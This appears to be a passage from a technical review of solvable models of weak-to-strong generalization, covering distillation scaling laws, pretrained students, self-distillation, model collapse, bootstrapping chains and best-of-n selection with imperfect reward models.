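In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) ask which linear labeling rule V produces the best student when the student is trained without a penalty and has fewer labels than dimensions. Such a student shrinks every weight, and whatever it cannot fit acts as noise. To compensate, the best V exaggerates the true weights in high-variance directions and understates them in low-variance ones. Even a supervisor that has the correct weights in the main directions and ignores the minor ones can provide better labels than the truth. But when variances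 follow a power law, the best V does not change the exponent at which the student's error falls with more labels. Constructing V also requires knowing the true weights, so it is a benchmark and not a training method.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find that the exponent can improve. Their supervisor and student are random-feature networks with ridge penalties. The main result is easiest to see when both networks are very wide. Suppose the truth's squared coefficients fall as i^(−1−b), where b is at most twice the decay rate a of the variances. A supervisor that learns about n^z components from n noisy labels makes two errors:

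- noise: n^z/n, or n^(−(1−z));
- missing components: n^(−bz).

The best balance is z = 1/(1 + b), where both errors fall as n^(−b/(1+b)). A supervisor with too small a penalty has a larger z, and its error comes mostly from noise. A student that learns fewer components can discard much of this noise.

When b = 2 and the supervisor learns n^0.8 components, its error falls only as n^(−0.2). Given enough pseudo-labels, the error of a student that learns n^(1/3) components falls as n^(−2/3), the fastest rate possible for this problem. With a million labels and ignoring constants, the supervisor learns about 63,000 components and has an error of 0.06, while the student learns 100 and has an error of 0.0001. Even if the supervisor learns n components, so that its error does not fall with more data, the student can still reach the best rate.

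Ildiz and colleagues compare the student with the same model trained on correct labels, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues compare it with its supervisor. They also prove that no student can improve the scaling exponent of an optimally tuned supervisor, although weak supervision can improve a poor exponent.

Without a penalty, a student with too few pseudo-labels fits the supervisor's noise and keeps a fixed share of what it would otherwise drop, as in the model of Zeinalpour and Najafi. Its error can be smaller than the supervisor's by a constant factor, but the part due to noise falls no faster than the supervisor's. To improve the exponent in the very wide case, the student needs more pseudo-labels than components it learns, and a penalty that stops it from learning more components.

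An exponent can also improve when the supervisor's labels contain no noise, provided the student is wider than its supervisor and the truth is concentrated in the leading components (b > a). It does not improve if both networks are extremely wide, because the error comes from the supervisor's limited width. The same condition explains the exponent of 2 in the early-stopping results. The supervisor there had unlimited correct labels but too few units to use them well, so it was not optimally tuned.

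### Whether more pseudo-labels help

More pseudo-labels are always better in Dong and colleagues' model, but they can eliminate the gain in Zeinalpour and Najafi's. The results differ because different factors limit the student once labels are plentiful.

| What keeps the supervisor's errors out | Effect of more pseudo-labels |
| --- | --- |
| Only the shortage of labels (same features, no penalty) | Needed at first to learn the truth; the gain then shrinks to zero as m approaches d |
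| The student's limited width | Harmful as m approaches the number of units, helpful well beyond it |
| A ridge penalty | Helpful, with diminishing returns |
| Features that the student lacks | Helpful until only the shared variance remains |
| Very many features and far fewer labels (Wu and Sahai) | Needed to pass the threshold; imitation expected once labels far outnumber features |

A penalty gives lasting protection only if it scales with the amount of data. Moniri and Hassani add the penalty to the average training error, so its strength relative to the labels stays the same as m grows. Wu, Chen and colleagues add it to the total error, so a constant penalty has a negligible effect once there are enough labels, and the student's width becomes the limiting factor.

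Testing a single value of m can therefore be misleading. In the example with 320 student units, tests with 100, 400 and 1,000 pseudo-labels would show a gain, a loss and another gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that gains also disappeared with too many labels in distillation experiments with language models. A fine-tuned language model typically has far more weights than labels, which resembles the first and last rows of the table. But it also has its own pretrained features, and its training usually stops early. Either could make extra labels harmless. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the number of labels while holding the stopping rule and the penalty per label fixed.

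## Solvable models of pretrained students

Most of the models so far give the student more units, a penalty or early stopping, but no prior knowledge of the task. A pretrained language model has such knowledge, and Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels only bring out what it already represents. Two papers from May 2026 add prior knowledge to solvable models. A 2025 model without pretraining shows how much of the gain can come from other sources.

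### A starting direction from unlabelled data

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single-index model, in which the correct answer depends on only one direction of the input x. The correct answer is f(B·x), the supervisor's label is f(V·x) and the student's output is f(W·x), where f is a known nonlinear function and all three weight vectors have length 1. The supervisor is frozen, and V has overlap c with B. The student sees each labelled example once.

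The function f has no linear or quadratic trend, which makes the task hard to learn from scratch. As the student's overlap with the target shrinks, the average pull towards the target shrinks at least as fast as the square of that overlap. A random start in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d, so in 10,000 dimensions the pull has at most about a ten-thousandth of its full strength, which is too weak to stand out from random fluctuations. If the number of labels grows only in proportion to d, a student with a random start learns nothing, even from correct labels, so the strong ceiling is below the supervisor.

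Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. The inputs have variance 1 + λ along a direction v and variance 1 in all others, and v has an overlap ρ with the truth. With u unlabelled examples per dimension, PCA finds nothing if uλ² is below 1. Above that threshold, the squared overlap between the PCA direction and v is (uλ² − 1)/(uλ² + λ), a standard result for inputs of this kind. Multiplying it by ρ² gives the start's squared overlap with the truth:

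R₀² = ρ² (uλ² − 1) / (uλ² + λ).

(Yao and colleagues have a 1 in place of the last λ, which is correct only for λ = 1.)

The start is closer to the truth than the supervisor is if R₀ is above c. This requires ρ > c, so no amount of unlabelled data helps if the dominant direction is less relevant to the task than the supervisor is. If ρ is large enough, the requirement on the data is

u > (1 + kλ) / (λ²(1 − k)), where k = c²/ρ².

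When the supervisor's overlap is 0.5 and the dominant direction has ρ = 0.7, the student needs 10.3 unlabelled examples per dimension at λ = 0.5, 3.1 at λ = 1, and 1.0 at λ = 2.

PCA cannot distinguish v from −v, so the student tries both and keeps the one that fits the weak labels better. At this stage, the labels contribute one bit of information, which a poor supervisor can supply as well as a good one.

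Weak labels can lead the student to choose the wrong sign for v, even though the choice is only one bit. The choice depends on the supervisor's overlap with v. Yao and colleagues argue that it is correct whenever the supervisor has a positive overlap with the truth, but the two overlaps can have opposite signs unless c² + ρ² is above 1. In the example the sum is 0.74, so a supervisor can have an overlap of 0.5 with the truth and −0.1 with v. Its labels would make the student start at an overlap of −0.7 with the truth. This almost never happens in high dimensions if the supervisor's errors point in a random direction. It requires errors that are systematically opposed to what the student learned in pretraining.

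### What training on the weak labels adds

After choosing the sign, the student trains on the weak labels, which the supervisor's own weights fit perfectly. Suppose it moves along the shortest arc from its start to the supervisor, and the errors of the two are perpendicular. On the way it passes through mixtures of both, in which their errors partly cancel, as with an ensemble of two supervisors. The best mixture has an overlap R given by

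R²/(1 − R²) = R₀²/(1 − R₀²) + c²/(1 − c²).

For a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, this gives:

| Overlap at the start | Highest overlap on the way | Overlap after unlimited training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Training a well-pretrained student on weak labels can improve it only slightly but can make it much worse. If the student's starting point and the supervisor make the same errors, no point on the arc between them outperforms the better of the two.

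The simulations of Yao and colleagues, in 200 dimensions with the same supervisor overlap, follow this pattern. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 were already closer to the truth than the supervisor before training. Their distance to the truth fell quickly, then slowly rose back towards the supervisor's. A more informative run used a dominant direction with ρ = 0.4. This student started farther from the truth than the supervisor but still overtook it with a suitable learning rate.

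The theorem does not establish this kind of overtaking, in which training on weak labels moves a student from behind its supervisor to ahead of it. It guarantees that a student that starts within a certain angle of the truth stays within that angle. If the supervisor is outside the angle, the student was ahead from the start. If the supervisor is inside, the theorem's assumptions make its bound on the student's final squared distance from the truth at least twice the supervisor's own squared distance, because training does not move a student that already has the supervisor's weights. The proven angle is also only 0.6° to 6.1° for three example functions, although simulations in the same paper suggest that about 50° can be enough.

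Yao and colleagues define success by prediction error but plot the distance between weight vectors. These measures can rank models differently when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The paper's main simulations use f(z) = z³ − 3z and λ = 15. With ρ = 0.7, a student at v has a larger overlap with the truth than a typical supervisor with c = 0.5, but about four times the supervisor's squared error. The student's weighted sum varies too much, and the cube magnifies the excess. If only the sign of the weighted sum mattered, the student would be wrong on 8% of inputs and the supervisor on 17%. So starting with a better direction helps more in classification than in this regression task.

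Yao and colleagues also tested language models at many stages of pretraining, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models. Models with about 1 billion parameters supplied labels indicating which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints (about the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded. With further pretraining, accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

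Over the first 50 checkpoints, the student's accuracy rose with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations with correct labels. The probe's accuracy explained 44% to 90% of the variance in the student's accuracy, compared with 26% to 45% for the model's pretraining loss. This fits the idea that training on weak labels draws on knowledge already in the model. However, the reported students were also linear classifiers on a frozen model, so some of the correlation comes from the setup.

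### Choosing a direction within a known subspace

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives the weak labels a larger role. The correct score of an input is a sum over several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. For each task, the student starts with an s-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but the direction itself is not specified. Separate groups of the student's hidden units handle separate tasks. The supervisor is a small network specialized in one task. It scores inputs that the student generates, nearly all of which lie in that task's subspace.

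The student clips each score z to a small range and trains on z·e^z instead of z itself. The expansion of z·e^z includes z², and squaring gives a quadratic trend to a function that lacks one. For a fourth-order function, the pull on a unit with overlap R then grows as R instead of R³. Units start with an overlap of about 1/√s, so if s = 128 the pull is initially about 128 times as strong, ignoring constants.

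Awano and Suzuki prove that about s^1.5 generated inputs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring a constant fraction of the task's units close to the right direction, regardless of the full input dimension. In their simulation, with 1,024 dimensions and s = 128, suitable units reached an overlap of about 0.95 with that direction within 10,000 steps. Units for a second task kept an overlap of about 1 with that task's direction, which had an overlap of 0.3 with the first task's direction.

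The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, using inputs from all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million steps, the first task's units had not converged. The second task's units had turned towards the first task's direction, reaching an overlap of about 0.8 with it, so the student was losing the second task before it had learned the first. But the comparison changes the inputs and the transformation of the labels as well as their source, so it is evidence for generating inputs in the right subspace, not for weak labels being better than correct ones.

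By the measure used for the earlier models, the proof guarantees the student no gain over its supervisor on the chosen task. The supervisor's error limits the guaranteed accuracy and must already be no larger than about 1/√s. Awano and Suzuki count the result as weak-to-strong generalization because the student also keeps its other skills, which the supervisor never had.

The selection also requires an even function f, with f(−z) = f(z), and not too many generated inputs from other tasks, which would blur the direction. A unit for another task is safe only if little of its weight vector lies in the target subspace. Awano and Suzuki analyse only the hidden units. If the student also refitted its output weights to the weak labels by ridge regression, the weights for the other tasks would shrink to zero, because the labels contain no information about those tasks.

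A student that knows a subspace can in principle make a real gain with a poorer supervisor than the theorem allows. A student confined to the subspace can learn only the part of V inside it. If the supervisor has an overlap of 0.5 with the truth and its error is spread evenly over the 1,024 dimensions, an eighth of the squared error lies inside the subspace, and the student's overlap would be 0.85. If all the error lies inside the subspace, the student's overlap stays at 0.5.

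### A hard feature learned from easy examples

The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* starts from random weights and still outperforms its supervisor. Each input resembles an image with three patches, two containing signals and one containing only noise. An easy signal always has the same sign for a given class, while a hard signal can appear as ν or −ν for the same class. The supervisor applies one linear filter to every patch, so its responses to ν and −ν have opposite signs even when both belong to the same class. It classifies nearly all inputs with an easy signal correctly but performs at chance on those with only hard signals.

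The student is a two-layer ReLU network, which can use separate filters for ν and −ν. It learns these filters from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can then use the hard signal on inputs without the easy one. The student thus uses weak labels to learn a feature that neither model had at the start. This requires a suitable architecture and enough examples that contain both signals.

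With scarce data, the student fits every label, right or wrong, by memorizing the noise patches. Whether it also learns the hard signal depends on

n p² |ν|⁴ / (σ⁴ d),

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both signals, |ν| the strength of the hard signal and σ the strength of the noise. Above one constant, the overfitting is benign and the error on new inputs is small. Below another, the error remains a fixed share of the inputs that have only hard signals. Because p enters squared, halving the share of mixed examples quadruples the number of labels needed.

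With abundant data, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes any noise. The paper proves that at a certain early point in training, the student answers every training input correctly, so it disagrees with its labels on exactly the inputs that the supervisor mislabelled.

Simulations show that further training can harm the student, but there is no proof. The likely cause is that correctly labelled examples soon contribute almost nothing to the gradient, because the student already fits them. The mislabelled examples, which contain only hard signals, then dominate the gradient and erase what the student had learned about those signals. In simulations with 2,000 dimensions, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 75 labels ended with about the same accuracy, and one trained on 2,000 labels ended with higher accuracy. A student trained on 20,000 labels became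 almost perfect and then got worse.

A test on modified images of handwritten digits gave less clear results. The researchers dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard and paired digits that were both odd or both even. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This rise and fall in the student's advantage matches the theory, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was as high as 4 points.

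### When the student also knows the supervisor's mistake

If weak labels mainly point to a capability that the student already has, a probe trained with correct labels should predict which students succeed. The checkpoint results of Yao and colleagues give some support to this prediction. On this account, a student without pretraining should also gain nothing, but the randomly initialized ReLU student and random-feature networks with early stopping are counterexamples. Finally, the supervisor's accuracy should hardly matter once it is high enough to pick out the right feature. In the simulations of Yao and colleagues, however, the student's final error kept falling as the supervisor's overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.95. Selecting an existing capability is therefore one mechanism among several, and even in models built around it, the labels also pass on the supervisor's errors.

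The hardest case for selection is a student that represents both the supervisor's mistaken rule and the true one. A language model trained on human text, for example, has probably seen both a common misconception and its correction. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a student learns whichever of the supervisor's mistakes its main representations can express. In this case, they can express all of them. The mistaken rule fits every label and the true rule does not, so the labels always favour the mistaken rule.

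A calculation with two features shows what could tip the choice. Let T be the correct answer and M the supervisor's answer, each +1 or −1. The student's output is aT + bM, and it trains on M with squared loss, starting from a = b = 0. Pretraining has made T the more prominent feature, so the student learns it S times as fast. If the supervisor's accuracy is q, the correlation between T and M is C = 2q − 1, and the weights follow

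da/dt = S [C(1 − b) − a]

db/dt = 1 − b − Ca.

The student answers every input correctly as long as a is larger than b. This holds at the start of training only if S is above 1/C. With an 80% accurate supervisor, the student must learn the truth at least 1.7 times as fast as the mistake, and with a 60% accurate one, at least five times as fast. For q = 0.8 and S = 100, the student answers every input correctly until about time 0.7, when it switches to the supervisor's answer on every input. The ReLU student can do the same, because it can copy its linear supervisor exactly by pairing each filter with its opposite.

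Even a strong prior belief in the truth can delay the switch by only a few dozen labels. Suppose a Bayesian student initially considers T a million times as likely as M and assumes that 10% of labels are wrong at random. Each label on which T and M differ multiplies the odds of M over T by nine. With an 80% accurate supervisor, they differ on about one label in five, so about 31 labels are enough to cancel the million-to-one preference. The student makes this error because it treats a systematic mistake as a series of independent ones.

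A few correct labels can be enough to choose between the early and the fully trained student, if they cover inputs where the two disagree. In the two-feature model, the students disagree only where the supervisor is wrong, so one reliable label on such an input shows which student to keep. Comparing the two checkpoints' predictions identifies these inputs without any correct labels. But even one reliable label may be hard to get if the weak supervisor is the best judge available.

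## Replica calculations: label errors passed from model to model

A trained student can become the next supervisor. In self-distillation, a model's predictions replace the labels of its own training examples, and a new model of the same kind learns from them. In self-training, the model labels new, unlabeled inputs. The original label errors can shrink, persist or build up, depending on what happens between rounds.

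### A classifier that relabels its own data

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, solve a case in which all the initial label errors are random. The inputs form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, centred one unit either side of the origin and with variance Δ in every direction. A share ρ of inputs belongs to the positive class, and noise flips each training label with probability θ. A linear classifier with a ridge penalty learns from these labels, then replaces all of them with its own predictions. The next classifier learns from the new labels, and the process repeats.

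Three order parameters determine the error. The alignment m is the amount by which class membership shifts the classifier's weighted sum. The norm Q is the squared length of the weights, scaled so that m/√Q is their overlap with the line joining the cluster centres. The bias b is a constant that the classifier adds to every weighted sum. The error against the correct classes is

error = ρ H((m + b)/√(ΔQ)) + (1 − ρ) H((m − b)/√(ΔQ)),

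where H(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. If the classes are equally common, the best bias is zero and the error is H(R/√Δ), where R is the overlap. A perfect direction still leaves some errors because the clusters run into each other. With Δ = 1, the minimum is 15.9%.

Calculating m, Q and b after several rounds requires extending the replica method. Each round has its own set of copies of the student, and all copies in one round take their labels from a single copy in the previous round. The order parameters include overlaps between students from different rounds, because all the students learn from the same inputs. Nobody has proved this calculation rigorously, but its predictions agree closely with simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

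The formulas become simple when the penalty is very strong and the classes are equally common. The first classifier is then a Hebbian student, and with α labels per dimension its overlap is given by

R² = α(1 − 2θ)² / [Δ + α(1 − 2θ)²].

Suppose Δ = 1, there are ten labels per dimension, and 30% of the labels are wrong. From the same description of the weights, we can calculate how the first classifier relabels its training set. It corrects 72% of the wrong labels and flips 16% of the correct ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to about 20%. A classifier that fitted every label would leave them all unchanged. The errors in the new labels are no longer random but follow from the first classifier's weights, so another round of relabelling cannot average them out in the same way.

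The table shows the error on new inputs when 30% of the original labels are wrong and Δ = 1. The penalty is very strong, and the pseudo-labels are the classifier's weighted sums.

| Labels per dimension | Before relabelling | After one round | After unlimited rounds | With correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 37.9% | 50.0% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 27.4% | 28.2% | 20.7% |
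| 10 | 21.6% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 17.0% |
| 100 | 16.6% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 16.0% |

The gain from one round is largest at moderate amounts of data, because the first classifier is too inaccurate to correct many labels when there are few and has little left to correct when there are many. Takanami and colleagues found the same pattern when they tuned the penalties in every round, with 40% of labels wrong and Δ = 0.5. Above about ten labels per dimension, three rounds brought the error close to that of a classifier trained on correct labels. Below about 0.2 labels per dimension, even ten rounds hardly helped.

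### Why too many rounds hurt

With a very strong penalty, each round of relabelling multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Repeated multiplication of this kind, known as the power method, converges to the direction in which the training inputs vary most. Self-distillation therefore ends up doing principal component analysis, and the squared overlap after unlimited rounds is

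R² = (α − Δ²) / (α + Δ)

if α is above Δ². This is the formula for the PCA start in the pretrained-student model, with a signal strength of 1/Δ. The flip rate θ has dropped out of it. All that the labels still contribute is the choice between the two signs of the direction. If α is below Δ², the main direction of the training inputs is unrelated to the classes, and the classifier ends up guessing.

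The best number of rounds lies between these extremes, where the weights combine information from the labels and the shape of the inputs. With two labels per dimension, the error in the example is lowest after four rounds, at 25.8%. Takanami and colleagues searched numerically for the best penalties and found that they start very high and then drop to zero. This schedule has the same effect as stopping early, because a round without a penalty only copies the labels it receives.

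*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds a similar U-shaped error curve for linear regression with more weights than labels. Error falls as the first rounds remove noise, then rises as later rounds lose more and more of the true rule. The paper also derives a form of cross-validation that chooses the stopping round from the training data alone. This works when the noise is random, but a systematic error that fits all the training labels would look like part of the rule.

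### Soft labels, unequal classes and a test on images

In the model studied by Takanami and colleagues, self-distillation helps mainly by correcting flipped labels. Its success is often explained differently, by the idea that soft labels, which express degrees of confidence, contain extra information about how inputs resemble one another. To test this, Takanami and colleagues set the flip rate to zero, which left no noise to remove. One round of self-distillation then lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points at every data size and cluster width they examined. With noisy labels, hard pseudo-labels, which give only the predicted class, achieved most of the gain where the gain was large. The best soft labels were more extreme than the first classifier's own probabilities, so the labels that help a student most need not be the supervisor's most accurate estimates.

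When the classes are unequal, a ridge penalty strong enough to improve the direction of the weights also makes the bias too large relative to them, because the penalty shrinks the weights but not the bias. The classifier then assigns most inputs to one class. Keeping the bias at its value from the first round largely solves this.

To check the theory on real images, the researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs and flipped 40% of the training labels. They trained only the last layer of ResNet-18, a pretrained image network with 512 features. One round of self-distillation gave a gain of about 5% at moderate data sizes and almost none with plentiful data. Hard pseudo-labels also helped considerably. The gains were smaller with ResNet-50, which had a lower error to begin with, and there was no meaningful gain without flipped labels. The researchers chose the penalties and the softness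 of the labels by the error on correctly labelled test images, so these gains are a best case. The experiment did not test labels from a weaker model, whose errors would depend on the image.

### New unlabelled inputs in every round

Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studies the same two clusters but starts from correct labels and brings in a new batch of unlabelled inputs each round. Students in different rounds then share no training inputs, so each depends on the past only through its immediate predecessor. In a large system, every weight behaves like

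new weight = (signal + carry-over × old weight + noise) / (confidence + penalty),

where the calculation supplies the signal, carry-over and confidence as fixed numbers and the noise as a Gaussian variable.

The best way to use pseudo-labels depends on the number of rounds. With only a few rounds, it is best to use nearly hard labels, discard the inputs the classifier is least sure about, and change the weights a lot each time. With hundreds of rounds, soft labels and a very small penalty λ work better. Each round then changes the weights only slightly. The improvement per round is proportional to λ, but the variance each round adds is proportional to λ², so the noise becomes negligible over many small steps.

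For squared loss, Takahashi obtains an explicit formula for the squared overlap M in this limit. With equally common classes and s equal to λ times the number of rounds,

M(s) = 1 / [1 + (1/M₀ − 1) e^(−s/τ)], where τ = ½ Δ(1 + Δ)(α_U − 1).

Here M₀ is the initial squared overlap and α_U is the number of unlabelled inputs per dimension in each batch. With Δ = 0.56, α_U = 2 and a penalty of 0.01, a classifier that starts at an overlap of 0.5 reaches 0.995 after about 250 rounds, and its error falls from 25% to 9%. This takes about 500 unlabelled inputs per dimension and no new labels. In the numerical results for logistic loss, self-training came close to matching a classifier trained on the same amount of correctly labelled data. The method fails badly if the batches are too small, and for squared loss the formula does not hold when α_U is 1 or less.

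The inputs explain why this result differs from the earlier finding that a student cannot improve by imitating a fixed supervisor with the same abilities. The penalty shrinks the weights in every direction, but least where the inputs vary most. In the two-cluster model, the inputs vary most along the line between the cluster centres, so the weights in other directions shrink faster. If some irrelevant property caused more variation than the class does, the same process would turn the classifier towards that property. Takanami and colleagues similarly warn that self-distillation may neglect or distort information in low-variance directions. Self-training can therefore remove errors scattered over many directions, but it reinforces a systematic error that coincides with a prominent feature of the data.

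Unequal class sizes again cause difficulty, because the weights keep shrinking while the bias does not. Takahashi fixes the bias at its initial value and gradually shifts the pseudo-labels from soft to hard. With both changes, self-training nearly matches training on correct labels even when one class makes up only 20% of the data.

### Relabelling that adds fresh noise

So far, the pseudo-labels have been a model's exact predictions. A language model usually samples its text at random, so a model trained on that text also receives new random errors. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) analyse this case for linear regression in *Model Collapse Demystified*. Each generation learns from T examples labelled by the previous model, with fresh noise of variance σ² added to every label.

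With d dimensions and no penalty, fitting noisy labels adds an error of σ²d/(T − d − 1). The additions are independent, so their variances add up, and generation n has an error of

n σ²d / (T − d − 1),

where generation 1 learns from the original data. The growth depends on the fresh noise. Without it, each later model would simply copy its predecessor, and the error would stay at its first value.

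Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, change one assumption. Their data accumulate, so generation n learns from the original examples and all n − 1 batches of synthetic ones together. The newest batch is only 1/n of the data, and its noise moves the weights by only 1/n as much. If e_i is the error that the noise in batch i would cause on its own, the weights of generation n are

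truth + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_n/n.

The variances now carry factors of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Suppose there are 100 dimensions, 1,101 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1, so the first model has an error of 0.1. If the true rule has length 1, a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The table also includes an intermediate case, which Dohmatob and colleagues describe, where generation n gets n batches of labels, all from the latest model. The values in that column are approximate.

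| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | Growing batches from the latest model | All data kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.163 |

When new data replaces the old in each generation, the tenth model is no better than one that always outputs zero. With larger synthetic batches, the error still grows, but only roughly as the logarithm of n. Keeping all the data stops the growth, but no later model has a lower expected error than the first. Every generation's error includes the first model's error e₁ in full, because the original examples that caused it are still in the training set.

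*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens both results, which concerned only the average error over many possible runs. It allows the inputs to differ between generations and shows that, with probability 1, the error diverges when data are replaced and does not diverge when they accumulate.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, the test loss rose from one generation to the next. Enlarging the synthetic set without keeping the original stories slowed the rise but did not stop it. When the stories accumulated across generations, the loss stayed level or fell. These results agree with the linear theory, except that it does not predict a fall.

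Loss rose faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, which makes their word choices less random. Random noise alone does not explain this, because less noise would slow the deterioration in the linear model. A likely reason is that low-temperature sampling favours common phrases and drops rare ones, a systematic distortion that every generation repeats.

### Systematic losses over generations

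In linear regression, a systematic loss can also compound without any noise. As in the earlier models with few pseudo-labels, a generation with fewer examples than dimensions (T < d) learns only the part of the rule that its inputs span. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if each generation gets new inputs with equal variance in all directions, the squared length of the rule is multiplied by T/d per generation. With half as many examples as dimensions, about 3% of it is left after five generations. If all generations use the same inputs, the loss occurs once and does not grow. A later model cannot recover the missing part even with plenty of data, because its labels no longer contain it.

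Mixing in correct labels reduces a systematic error but doesn't eliminate it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) considers training data in which a share p of the labels comes from a fixed wrong rule, at a squared distance c² from the true rule. An unpenalized linear student learns roughly the weighted average of the two rules, so its error approaches p²c² as the number of examples grows. If 10% of the labels come from a wrong rule with c² = 1, this limit is 0.01. Lowering it requires a smaller share of wrong labels or a wrong rule closer to the true one.

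### Chains of slightly stronger models

One proposal for supervising a much stronger model is to have a weak model supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on up to the model of interest. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

A small calculation shows how such a chain affects different errors. Suppose the first supervisor's output contains the truth at 90% of its full strength, plus two errors. One has a total length of 0.3 and is spread over many minor directions. The other has a length of 0.2 and lies in a single prominent direction. Each student stops training early, after learning 95% of what its labels contain in the prominent directions, which include the direction of the truth, and 50% of what they contain in the minor ones.

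| Model | Scattered errors relative to truth | Prominent mistake relative to truth | Squared error | Wrong signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First supervisor | 33% | 22% | 0.140 | 12.1% |
| First student | 18% | 22% | 0.080 | 8.8% |
| Second student | 9% | 22% | 0.073 | 7.5% |
| Third student | 5% | 22% | 0.083 | 7.1% |

The scattered errors almost disappear, but the prominent mistake keeps its size relative to the truth, so the share of wrong signs cannot fall below 7.0%, however long the chain. The squared error starts to rise at the third student because each student also loses some of the truth. Students that learned the prominent directions completely would avoid that loss but would also copy the whole mistake.

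In this calculation the intermediate models only filter labels, and a single student with a better stopping time could filter them just as well. Real intermediate models could also add information, because each has learned from other data in pretraining. The mixing formula for pretrained students gives an estimate of the possible gain. In the earlier example, a student that started at an overlap of 0.7 reached at most 0.75 under a supervisor at 0.5. With an intermediate model that starts at 0.6 between them, the final overlap is 0.81 if all three models have independent errors and both students stop at the best moment. The gain is smaller if the errors are shared, and models from one family trained on similar text probably share many of them. If each student instead trains until it matches its labels, the final overlap is 0.5, with or without the intermediate model.

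The direct tests so far are encouraging but limited. Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping on chess puzzles, with two intermediate model sizes between the weak supervisor and the largest student. It improved PGR, especially for the largest students. As the gap between supervisor and student widened, accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping but levelled off with direct supervision. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), bootstrapping through one intermediate model also gave better results than direct supervision, but the final student was always Mistral-7B.

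These tests measured whether the final student improved, so they do not show whether the intermediate models filtered out scattered errors or contributed knowledge of their own. Replacing the intermediate models with ones of the supervisor's size and pretraining would help distinguish the two, since such models could filter errors but would have little new knowledge to add. Burns and colleagues expect that simple bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In the solvable models, a mistake that is easy for every model in the chain to learn reaches the last student intact, which gives one reason for that caution.

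## Choosing among answers with an imperfect reward model

An imperfect supervisor can be useful even if no student trains on its labels. In best-of-n selection, also called best-of-k, a strong model proposes several answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Selection doesn't average out random errors the way a student trained on many labels does, because an answer can win either by being good or by having a score that is too high.

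### A generator, a reward and the truth

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) solves a model of this procedure using deterministic equivalents. The generator is a linear regression model trained on noisy examples of the truth. For each input, it draws k independent answers from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If inputs vary equally in all directions, m is the correct answer shrunk towards zero.

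The reward model has its own weights, which may be wrong. They define a target r for each input, and an answer y gets the score −(y − r)². The procedure picks one of the k answers with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 0 it always picks the answer with the highest score, and at very high T it picks almost uniformly at random.

If y* is the correct answer, the generator error is m − y* and the reward error is r − y*. The final error is the expected squared distance between the chosen answer and y*. With only one answer to choose from, this error is (m − y*)² + s².

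At T = 0 the chosen answer is the one closest to r. Each answer has some probability p of landing within a small distance of r, so the chance that all k answers miss is (1 − p)^k. This goes to zero as k grows, however small the distance. The chosen answer therefore converges to r, and

error → (r − y*)².

With unlimited answers, the final error is the reward model's squared error. The generator only affects how many answers it takes to reach that error.

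The table gives the error at T = 0 for three combinations of generator mean and reward target, with the correct answer and the spread both set to 1.

| Number of answers | Generator 0, target 1 (correct) | Generator 0, target 2 | Generator 2, target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
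| 20 | 0.018 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 |

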